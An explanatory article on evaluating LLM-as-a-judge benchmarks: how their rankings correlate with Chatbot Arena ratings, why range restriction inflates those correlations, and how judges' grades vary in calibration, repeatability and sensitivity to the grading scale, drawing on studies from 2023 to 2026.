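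Checking facts requires a different kind of evidence, such as a reference solution or an expert with a search engine. Arena itself launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by human preference.

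## Correlation across models

A judge that agrees with people on about 70% of close contests is unreliable for any single answer, but to produce a leaderboard it only has to rank chatbots in roughly the order that voters would. Researchers usually test this by correlating benchmark scores with Arena ratings, and they often report correlations above 0.9. The results depend heavily on which models they include, and recent comparisons of strong models have found much lower correlations.

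### Three measures of correlation

A correlation of 1 means two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises as the other falls. Studies of model judges use three versions of this measure.

Pearson correlation measures how close the models lie to a straight line on a chart of benchmark scores against Arena ratings:

$$r = \frac{u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_n v_n}{n}$$

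Here $n$ is the number of models, $u_i$ is how many standard deviations model $i$'s benchmark score is above the average for all the models, and $v_i$ is the same for its Arena rating. Both are negative for a model that is below average.

Spearman's rho uses only the models' ranks. With $n$ models and no ties, and with $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

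Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so one model that is three places out lowers it as much as nine models that are each one place out.

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is the easiest to interpret, since the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings is $(1 + \tau)/2$. A tau of 0.6 means 80% of pairs match. Tau is usually lower than rho for the same two rankings, so a tau value shouldn't be compared directly with a rho value.

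None of these measures depends on the level of the scores. If a judge took two points off every grade, all three correlations would stay the same. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a model judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Three different judges put the same five models in the same order, so the rank correlation between any two judges is 1. But Mistral Large's win rate was 33% with one judge, 28% with another and 46% with the third.

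A correlation between model averages also doesn't show how often the judge and voters agree on individual answers, or the margin of error on each average.

### The June 2023 leaderboard

When LMSYS added MT-Bench scores to its leaderboard in June 2023, it reported a "high correlation" with the Arena ratings but did not give a coefficient. Its table lists both the score and the rating for 20 models, which is enough to calculate one.

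| Model | MT-Bench score | Arena rating | MT-Bench rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 1227 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 1130 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude-v1 | 7.90 | 1178 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 7.85 | 1156 | 4 | 3 |
| Guanaco-33B | 6.53 | 1065 | 5 | 5 |
| PaLM-Chat-Bison | 6.40 | 1038 | 6 | 8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 1061 | 7 | 6 |
| WizardLM-13B | 6.35 | 1048 | 8 | 7 |
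| Vicuna-7B | 6.00 | 1008 | 9 | 9 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 5.42 | 956 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT4All-13B-Snoozy | 5.41 | 986 | 11 | 11 |
| Koala-13B | 5.35 | 992 | 12 | 10 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 930 | 13 | 14 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.50 | 905 | 14 | 16 |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | 4.32 | 924 | 15 | 15 |
| RWKV-4-Raven-14B | 3.98 | 950 | 16 | 13 |
| Dolly-V2-12B | 3.28 | 850 | 17 | 19 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 3.04 | 897 | 18 | 17 |
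| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 2.75 | 871 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 826 | 20 | 20 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 40, so Spearman's rho is $1 - 240/7980$, or 0.97. The Pearson correlation is 0.98. Of the 190 pairs of models, 177 are in the same order on both lists and 13 are reversed, which makes Kendall's tau 0.86. No model's rank differs by more than three places between the two lists.

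The straight line that best fits these data rises by about 59 Arena points for each MT-Bench point. By the Elo formula, a chatbot that scores one point higher than another on MT-Bench should win about 58% of their battles. The line typically misses a model's Arena rating by about 24 points.

MT-Bench scores matched the Arena ratings much more closely than scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did. The same table lists MMLU scores for 19 of the 20 models, and their Spearman correlation with the Arena ratings is 0.80, compared with 0.97 for MT-Bench on the same 19. Two models, FastChat-T5 and LLaMA-13B, account for half of the squared rank differences between MMLU and the Arena, because they rank in the middle on MMLU but near the bottom in the Arena.

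### How a wide range of models raises the correlation

In all 13 reversed pairs, the two models' Arena ratings are less than 50 points apart. The table has 38 pairs that close, and MT-Bench agrees with the voters on 25 of them, about two thirds. It agrees with the voters on all of the other 152 pairs. For the close pairs alone, Kendall's tau is only 0.32.

Most of the 0.97 correlation therefore comes from models that are easy to tell apart. GPT-4's rating is 401 points above LLaMA-13B's, and almost any reasonable test would rank GPT-4 higher. Conversely, when a sample includes only similar cases, the correlation falls even if the measurement is just as good, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

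The size of the effect follows from how Pearson correlation relates to the errors around the best-fitting line:

$$r = \sqrt{1 - \frac{s^2}{S^2}}$$

Here $S$ is the standard deviation of the Arena ratings and $s$ is the standard deviation of their distances from the line. In the June 2023 table, $S$ is about 113 and $s$ about 24, which gives a correlation of 0.98. If $s$ stayed at 24, the benchmark would be equally accurate, but the correlation would fall to 0.88 if $S$ were 50 and to 0.60 if $S$ were 30.

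The top four models in the table are GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and Claude-instant. GPT-3.5 ranks second on MT-Bench but fourth among voters, which reduces Spearman's rho for these four to 0.4. Even that figure is partly due to GPT-4's clear lead on both lists, and without GPT-4, rho for the other three is −0.5. For the next four models in the table, rho is also 0.4.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop among 18 models that ranked highly in the Arena in July 2024. The researchers calculated Kendall's tau using only pairs whose ratings differed by less than a set limit. They excluded pairs with overlapping Arena confidence intervals because the votes hadn't clearly settled their order. As the limit was lowered, tau fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and method. With GPT-4o as judge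 on AlpacaEval's questions, it fell by about 0.25 for models roughly 40 rating points apart.

A correlation of 0.97 across a wide range of models is weak evidence that a benchmark will pick the better of two versions of the same chatbot.

### What four or nine models can show

The correlation of 0.4 for the top four models isn't good evidence against MT-Bench either. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and 9 of those have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.4 with the Arena's order, so a random ranking would do at least as well 37.5% of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

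Very small changes in the grades can also change the correlation a lot. If GPT-4 had graded about 15 of GPT-3.5's 160 answers one point lower, GPT-3.5 would have dropped to fourth place and the correlation would have been 1. MMLU has a higher correlation than MT-Bench on these four models, with a rho of 0.8, but a clearly lower one over the whole table.

The order of GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 depends on which turn of MT-Bench is scored. Claude-v1 led by 8.15 to 8.08 on the first turn, as it did in the Arena ratings, and GPT-3.5 led by 7.81 to 7.65 on the second. Most Arena conversations are a single exchange, so the first turn may match them better. LMSYS published separate scores for each turn for ten of the models with Arena ratings. First-turn scores order 2 of the 45 pairs among them differently from the Arena ratings, and combined scores order 4 differently, but this difference is too small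 to settle the question.

Nine models leave less room for chance than four, but still a lot. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models. Kendall's tau against the Arena ranking was 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.778 for the panel. The study's nine models make 36 pairs, so these values correspond to 30 pairs in the Arena's order for GPT-4 and 32 for the panel. A difference of two pairs can come from moving one model up two places, and GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second when voters had it fourth.

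*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had pairs of chatbots debate each other over several rounds while a committee of five models chose the winner. With nine chatbots, the Spearman correlation with Arena ratings was 0.917, and it fell to 0.883 when the committee members did not discuss their verdicts. Two neighbouring chatbots swapping places in the ranking can be enough to produce that difference. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.917 from nine models runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.98.

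### Published correlations since 2023

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval has one of the highest published correlations with Chatbot Arena ratings. For each of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answer with a baseline model's and gives a probability that the chatbot's is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. Because the judge favoured longer answers, Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the verdict depends on the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. This raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

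The improvement is a little uncertain, even with 38 models. When Dubois and colleagues resampled the data, the p-value was 0.07 for the comparison with the uncorrected benchmark and 0.06 for MT-Bench, for which they had 34 models.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena conversations. A GPT-4 model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a baseline. The paper tested Arena-Hard and its predecessors on the top 20 models of April 2024. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Arena*, later compared many benchmarks and their own method, in which all the models judge one another, on sets of 15, 30 and 66 models.

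| Benchmark | Source of the result | Models | Spearman correlation with Arena ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Calculated from the June 2023 table | 20 | 0.97 |
| AlpacaEval | Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.94 |
| Length-Controlled AlpacaEval | Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench | Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.90 |
| Length-Controlled AlpacaEval | Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.93 |
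| MT-Bench | Zhao and colleagues | 9 or fewer | 0.83 |
| Length-Controlled AlpacaEval | Zhao and colleagues | 9 or fewer | 0.82 |
| Arena-Hard | Zhao and colleagues | 9 or fewer | 0.86 |
| Auto-Arena | Zhao and colleagues | 15 | 0.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Yin and colleagues | 66 | 0.94 |
| Decentralized Arena | Yin and colleagues | 66 | 0.97 |

Zhao and colleagues describe all the results marked "9 or fewer" here as covering nine models. Nine models without ties can't produce MT-Bench's exact figure of 0.8286, but six can, so some of the benchmarks probably had scores for only some of the nine.

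A benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena can vary considerably depending on which models are included. For Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, it is 0.98 across 38 models of widely varying quality, 0.92 across 20 leading models and 0.82 across nine or fewer. These differences are larger than most of the differences between benchmarks within one study, so it makes little sense to compare a 0.98 from one paper with a 0.93 from another. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard, but they use a version of the Arena ranking that covers only hard prompts and adjusts for style.

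A benchmark can have a high correlation and still be easy to manipulate. The original AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.94. Yet a GPT-4 Turbo model had a win rate of 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. The length correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The original correlation was high because most developers weren't yet exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers enough to change the ranking much.

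A benchmark can also correlate highly with Arena ratings without using a judge. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, MixEval, whose questions have fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.965 with 66 models, higher than AlpacaEval 2.0. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reached 0.90. Neither involves judging one open-ended answer against another. Models that know more and reason better also tend to write answers that people prefer, so any decent test of general ability will rank models much as the Arena does. A similar ranking from a judge is therefore only weak evidence that the judge recognizes what people like in an answer.

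### Why MT-Bench stopped separating strong models

In June 2023, GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best-fitting line through that month's MT-Bench scores and Arena ratings reaches 10 at a rating of about 1,267, only 40 points above GPT-4's. Arena ratings have no maximum, so better models could keep rising in the Arena while their MT-Bench scores could rise by only about one point.

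By April 2024, many leading models' MT-Bench scores were too close to tell apart. Among the 20 models that Li and colleagues tested, MT-Bench had a Kendall's tau of 0.64, which means that it reversed 34 of the 190 pairs, up from 13 in the June 2023 table. It put the other 156 pairs in the voters' order, but most of those gaps were within the margin of error. Only 43 of the 190 pairs (22.6%) had confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The Spearman correlation of 0.90 doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it is calculated from ranks alone.

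Part of the reason is that the questions had become too easy. In 2023, the follow-up questions helped separate weak models from strong ones. Vicuna-7B lost 1.39 points from the first turn to the second and WizardLM-13B lost 1.53, while GPT-4 lost nothing. Once most leading models could handle a follow-up as well as GPT-4, the second turn no longer separated them. With only 80 questions, the margin of error was also too wide to distinguish models by the small gaps that remained.

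GPT-4 was probably also a limit as the judge. To separate two models about as good as itself, it has to find faults in answers that it might have written, and it had already accepted wrong mathematical solutions in 2023.

The MT-Bench questions were still useful. When Yin and colleagues had many models compare pairs of answers to them, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of about 0.96 with the Arena's. With Llama-3-70B as the only judge, the correlation was 0.82. The models being ranked covered a wide range of ability, which tends to raise any benchmark's correlation, but the result suggests that grading from 1 to 10 missed differences that direct comparison could detect.

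When LMSYS (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, it proposed assessing benchmarks both by their agreement with human preference and by their separability, meaning how many pairs of models their scores can separate with confidence.

### Which design choices matter

A benchmark with a model judge combines a set of questions, a judge, a judging format and a method for turning verdicts into scores. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in several of these, so their published correlations don't show which difference matters. Gao and colleagues varied them separately, with two sets of questions, twelve judges and 18 chatbots. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations with Arena ratings. For the last column, the judges graded answers one at a time, and the researchers then turned the grades into wins and losses on each question.

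| Questions | Judge | Pairwise comparison | Average grade | Grades turned into wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
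| AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The choice of judge affects the correlation most. With pairwise comparison on the Arena-Hard questions, correlations range from 0.94 for GPT-4o to 0.28 for the two weakest judges, Llama-2-7B and an early Mistral 7B model.

Harder questions also improve agreement with the Arena. With pairwise comparison, all twelve judges matched the Arena better on Arena-Hard's questions than on AlpacaEval's. Gao and colleagues write that this was always the case, but their results include exceptions. When they turned Llama-3.1-70B's grades into wins, for example, the correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's questions and 0.72 on Arena-Hard's.

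The choice between grading and comparing matters much more for weak judges than for strong ones. GPT-4o's average grades did slightly better than its pairwise verdicts on the Arena-Hard questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's average grades were almost useless. Gao and colleagues found that weaker judges gave most answers very similar grades. Averaging those grades leaves models with nearly identical scores, but comparing them question by question preserves small differences. Switching to question-by-question comparison raised Llama-3.1-70B's correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.56 to 0.88 without any new judgments. The method relied on unusually fine grades, each calculated by averaging the numbers from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each number. With whole-number grades, many of the small differences would have been ties.

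More detailed verdicts usually lowered the correlation. When Gao and colleagues let judges say whether an answer was slightly or much better, instead of only naming a winner, GPT-4o's correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.88 to 0.66. They suggest that weaker judges have trouble following more complicated instructions, though that explanation fits GPT-4o less well. The rule for combining the verdicts may also matter, since it counted "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better".

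With a limited budget, it was better to use more questions than to compare more pairs of models on each one.

Gao and colleagues ranked the judges by how often they matched human choices in individual comparisons, and then by how well their combined verdicts on the same data reproduced the human ranking of the chatbots. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, and the best judge of individual answers wasn't always the best for a leaderboard. A developer who picks a judge for its record on one of these tasks may therefore get worse results on the other.

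### The choice of baseline in 2026

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval save money by comparing every model with a single baseline instead of with every other model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. Five judges compared every pair of 22 recent models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. This made it possible to work out the ranking that each model would have produced as the baseline.

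With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.90 with the judge's own ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with the Arena's human ranking. A tau of 0.48 means that the two rankings put about 74% of the 231 pairs in the same order and reversed the other 60 or so. The tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline.

The worst baseline was o3, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the 22. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to the baseline, the result doesn't help to rank them. Very weak baselines don't help much either, because nearly every model beats them. Models in the middle of the ranking worked best. This evidence suggests that AlpacaEval's baseline in March 2024, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was poorly placed, because it was at the top of AlpacaEval's length-controlled leaderboard.

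Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different results against the baseline. They found that 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the baseline, and 61% with the smaller o3 Mini. If one model does better than another in 55% of the informative cases, researchers need 617 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about 1,000 prompts with o3 Mini and nearly 1,400 with o3, and Arena-Hard has fewer than either number.

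The larger problem is the judges' low agreement with voters, which a better baseline doesn't solve. Even when the judges compared all pairs, which requires no baseline, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was only 0.33 to 0.51. Adding prompts made DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking more stable but hardly changed its average agreement with the human ranking, which suggests that random errors are not the main cause.

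Some of the mismatch probably comes from the prompts. Arena-Hard consists of difficult technical questions and creative writing tasks, while the human ranking covers everything visitors ask. As with single battles, closer contests and preferences shared by the judges may also contribute, and adding prompts would not correct a shared preference. All five judges were open models, so commercial ones might do somewhat better. The strongest of the five, GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.51 when comparing all pairs, and the smallest, Qwen3 8B, reached 0.33.

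## Calibration of individual grades

Some uses of a model judge, such as filtering out poor answers or reporting that a new version gained half a point, depend on the grades as well as the ranking. In most studies, these grades differ from people's even when the judge ranks answers well. Older judges working without a reference answer tend to be too generous, while many recent judges are harsher than people.

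### Calibration and three similar properties

A judge's grades are calibrated if the answers that it grades 8 have an average human grade of 8, and likewise for every other grade. With $J$ for the judge's grade and $H$ for the human grade of the same answer, this means

$$E[H \mid J = g] = g \quad \text{for every grade } g$$

Discrimination means giving better answers higher grades, whatever the exact values of those grades. One way to measure it is the probability that the judge grades the better of two answers higher, counting a tie as half. Random grading gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When each answer is either right or wrong, statisticians call this measure AUROC.

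A judge can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. If human grades average 6.2, a judge that gives every answer 6.2 is calibrated, but its grades don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. A judge that always grades exactly two points above the human grade has perfect discrimination, but every grade is wrong.

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same answer the same grade every time. A judge that gives every answer 6.2 is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not prove that grades are accurate.

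A judge's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a judge reports a 60% probability each time it grades an answer 8, and 60% of those grades are correct, its confidence is calibrated even though 40% of the grades are wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of a written judgment. Its probabilities were calibrated on yes-or-no criteria. When it graded learners' essays on a scale with several levels, it matched the human grade only 13.4% of the time.

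### An example with five answers

In this invented example, people and a model judge grade the same five answers from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Human grade | Judge's grade | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| C | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| D | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The judge orders eight of the ten pairs of answers correctly and ties the other two, so its discrimination is 0.9, and Spearman's rho is 0.95. But the judge's grades are off by two points on average, and only one is right. A filter that kept answers graded 8 or higher would keep four using the judge's grades but two using people's.

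The judge's grades are too high on average, and they span only two points, while the human grades span six. Subtracting two points from each grade would fix the average, but the errors would still average 1.2 points, because the judge would now be too harsh on the best answers. A separate correction for each grade, learned from answers that people have graded, would do better. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compares several methods of this kind. None of them can separate B from C, because the judge gave both the same grade.

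To detect such errors, some researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, in a version that measures absolute agreement. For two sets of grades and a large sample, it is approximately

$$\text{ICC} \approx \frac{2\,s_{HJ}}{s_H^2 + s_J^2 + (\bar{H} - \bar{J})^2}$$

Here $s_{HJ}$ is the covariance of the human and judge grades, $s_H^2$ and $s_J^2$ are their variances, and $\bar{H}$ and $\bar{J}$ are their averages. The ICC is 1 only if the two sets of grades are identical, and a difference in either average or spread lowers it. For the five answers, the ICC is about 0.4, although the Pearson correlation is 0.98.

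### Grades crowded near the top

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve open models grade answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt came with one answer that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but the rejected ones did not score much lower. Qwen2.5-70B and Selene-1, a model trained for judging, gave the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8.

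Such similar grades produce many ties. Girrbach and colleagues report how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 when ties counted as correct and when they didn't, which is enough to work out how often each judge tied and how often it disagreed.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer graded higher | Tie | Rejected answer graded higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
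| Qwen2.5-70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale produces fewer ties, but this helps only if the judge can tell the answers apart. When Llama 70B used ten grades instead of five, the additional correct orderings outnumbered the additional wrong ones by more than two to one. For InternLM2.5-20B the two were about equal, so it ordered the newly separated answers about as well as chance.

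This experiment shows poor discrimination, though in older open models and with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. It doesn't establish that the high grades are miscalibrated, because a rejected answer can still be good and there were no human grades to check against.

Crowding also occurs with newer judges. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to 2,284 questions from six benchmarks, using a scale of 0 to 5, and gave the top grade in 78.9% of cases. Many of these grades were probably deserved, since more than half of the questions were in mathematics, science and coding, where an answer can be completely correct. But on the open-ended prompts from Arena-Hard, its grades averaged 97.4% of the maximum, which leaves almost no room for a better answer to score higher.

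How closely grades crowd together depends on the questions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Six of the questions, mostly free writing, had no published marking criteria. On these, the answers' average grades had a standard deviation of only 4% of full marks, compared with 22 to 28% on the other questions. The same models wrote and graded the answers throughout, so weak judges can't fully explain the crowding. Free-writing answers may also be harder to tell apart.

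### Grades that change between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Girrbach and colleagues had model judges grade every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave an answer its most common grade 70 to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40 to 50% of the time. When a judge's average grades for good and bad answers differ by only about a point, a one-point change between runs is enough to hide the difference.

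In papers from 2026, how often a judge repeats its own score varies with the task. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers of three Claude models five times at the same temperature. For each model, between 86 and 90% of the 9,045 answers got the same score in all five runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored computer-generated versions of tables. Three identical gradings agreed in 68.6% of 312 cases, and the largest difference was 25 points. Most differences were much smaller, but the scores were meant to pick the best of eight versions of each table, and all three runs picked the same version for only 64% of the tables. Pairwise verdicts also vary. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning Arena-Hard's judge with no changes gave a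 different outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

Grades vary less when the judge reasons more. When GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same exam answer repeatedly, the standard deviation was 8% of full marks at low reasoning effort and 4% at high effort. But in Lin's experiment, grades varied least on questions with no marking criteria, because the judge gave nearly every answer about 85%.

A judge can also give consistent grades that are wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people graded 300 answers from GPT-2, a very small early model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small judge models graded each answer three times, using a rubric that described five ranges of the scale.

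| Judge | Same grade in all three runs | Pearson correlation with people | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | 27.7 points | +23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | 18.6 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B's grades were more repeatable than the other judge's but less accurate. Most of its error came from grades that were too high, but on mathematics questions its correlation with the human grades was only 0.03, so correcting its average would not have helped much there. The nine people's grades had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, so human inconsistency can't explain the errors. Both judges are small models from older generations, and these numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones.

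### Grades that depend on how the scale is numbered

A consistent judge would give the same answer equivalent grades on different scales. Kim and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5-mini grade the same answers against the same criteria on thirteen scales, then converting all grades to a range of 0 to 100. On average, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points from the grade on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs.

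The scales that changed grades the most in this comparison were ones nobody would normally use, such as 0.74 to 1.48, which moved 24% of grades by more than 10 points. Common scales had smaller effects. Replacing a 0–5 scale with 0–10 moved 6.2% of grades that far on Arena-Hard and 20.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

Results on the odd scales suggest that the judge picks familiar round numbers near the top instead of placing each answer in proportion between the two ends. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 converts to only 80 points out of 100, so answers that would have got full marks on the 0–5 scale appeared much worse. When the researchers added an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of mathematics grades that differed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard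 it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognize than "correct".

Grades on MT-Bench are particularly sensitive to the grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models grade the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then measured how consistent each model's grades were across the scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) averaged 0.74 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.95 on a test of recognizing toxic text. On MT-Bench it was 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for Mistral-7B.

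### The right order with the wrong distances

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026), a model judge and a person agreed on which version of the code was better but not on how much better. Decompiled code is hard-to-read code that a tool reconstructs from a finished program. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote it to be clearer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human rater graded both versions from 1 to 5. Their grades for overall usefulness on 20 pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and both almost always preferred the rewritten code.

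| Rater | Original code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge's gap between good and bad was 2.8 times the person's, so the judge exaggerated the difference, whereas crowding would have hidden it. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the original code, which the person found moderately useful and the judge found almost useless. The exaggeration was smaller for the usefulness of comments, where the judge's gap was only 1.1 times the person's, perhaps because the decompiled code had few useful comments to disagree about.

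There was only one human rater, who had no experience of analysing decompiled programs, so it isn't clear whether the judge's gap or the rater's was closer to the truth. When the rater graded four of the pairs again, only 25% of the grades were the same. Asjad therefore draws no conclusions from individual grades, but the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs, which random inconsistency is unlikely to produce. A team deciding whether to pay for such rewriting would see a much larger benefit in the judge's grades than in the rater's.

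### High correlation with different severity

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models grade 1,994 answers against reference answers, and had three people grade each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The scores of 36 models correlated with the average human grade at 0.80 or higher. The study then used Cohen's kappa to check whether the grades themselves matched. Only 27 of the 36 agreed with people about as well as, or better than, people agreed with each other. In a hypothetical example from the study, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45.

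Han and colleagues set a favourable task, with three possible grades and a reference answer, and half of the judges passed both tests. The differences were much larger for essays, which have no correct answer to compare with. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The judges' correlations with the human grades were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades ranged from 30 points above the human average, for Llama-3.3-70B, to 189 points below it, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

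Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but was 147 points too harsh. Someone who chose a judge by correlation would have picked it over Llama-3.3-70B, which had a correlation of 0.50 but an average much closer to the human one. The choice of judge matters a great deal when the passing mark is 600. Amazon's Nova Lite gave failing grades to 56% of all the essays even though their human grades were high enough to pass.

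The human grades came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about who gave them, so the finding that the judges are too harsh is somewhat uncertain. The 219-point spread between the judges doesn't depend on those grades. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each graded. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the spread between the judges' averages was 15 to 33% of it. Averaging repeated grades made the judges' grades steadier but no less harsh.

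Harshness can also vary with essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human grade for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. An essay with a very high human grade is more likely to have been graded too generously, so almost any second grade will be lower. Sunkavalli avoided this artefact on the English essays by sorting them with one person's grades and measuring the judges against another's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they did not compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth. A correction learned on one kind of writing may therefore be wrong for another.

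### How well people agree on grades

Human grades are inconsistent too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with human raters on nine sets of answers and essays. On the six sets with several raters and graded scales, one person's grade matched the rounded average of the others only 51 to 73% of the time. Three inexpensive models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) sometimes matched the human grade at least as often. On explanations written for a general audience, for example, the models matched the human grade 65 to 72% of the time, while people matched each other 55% of the time.

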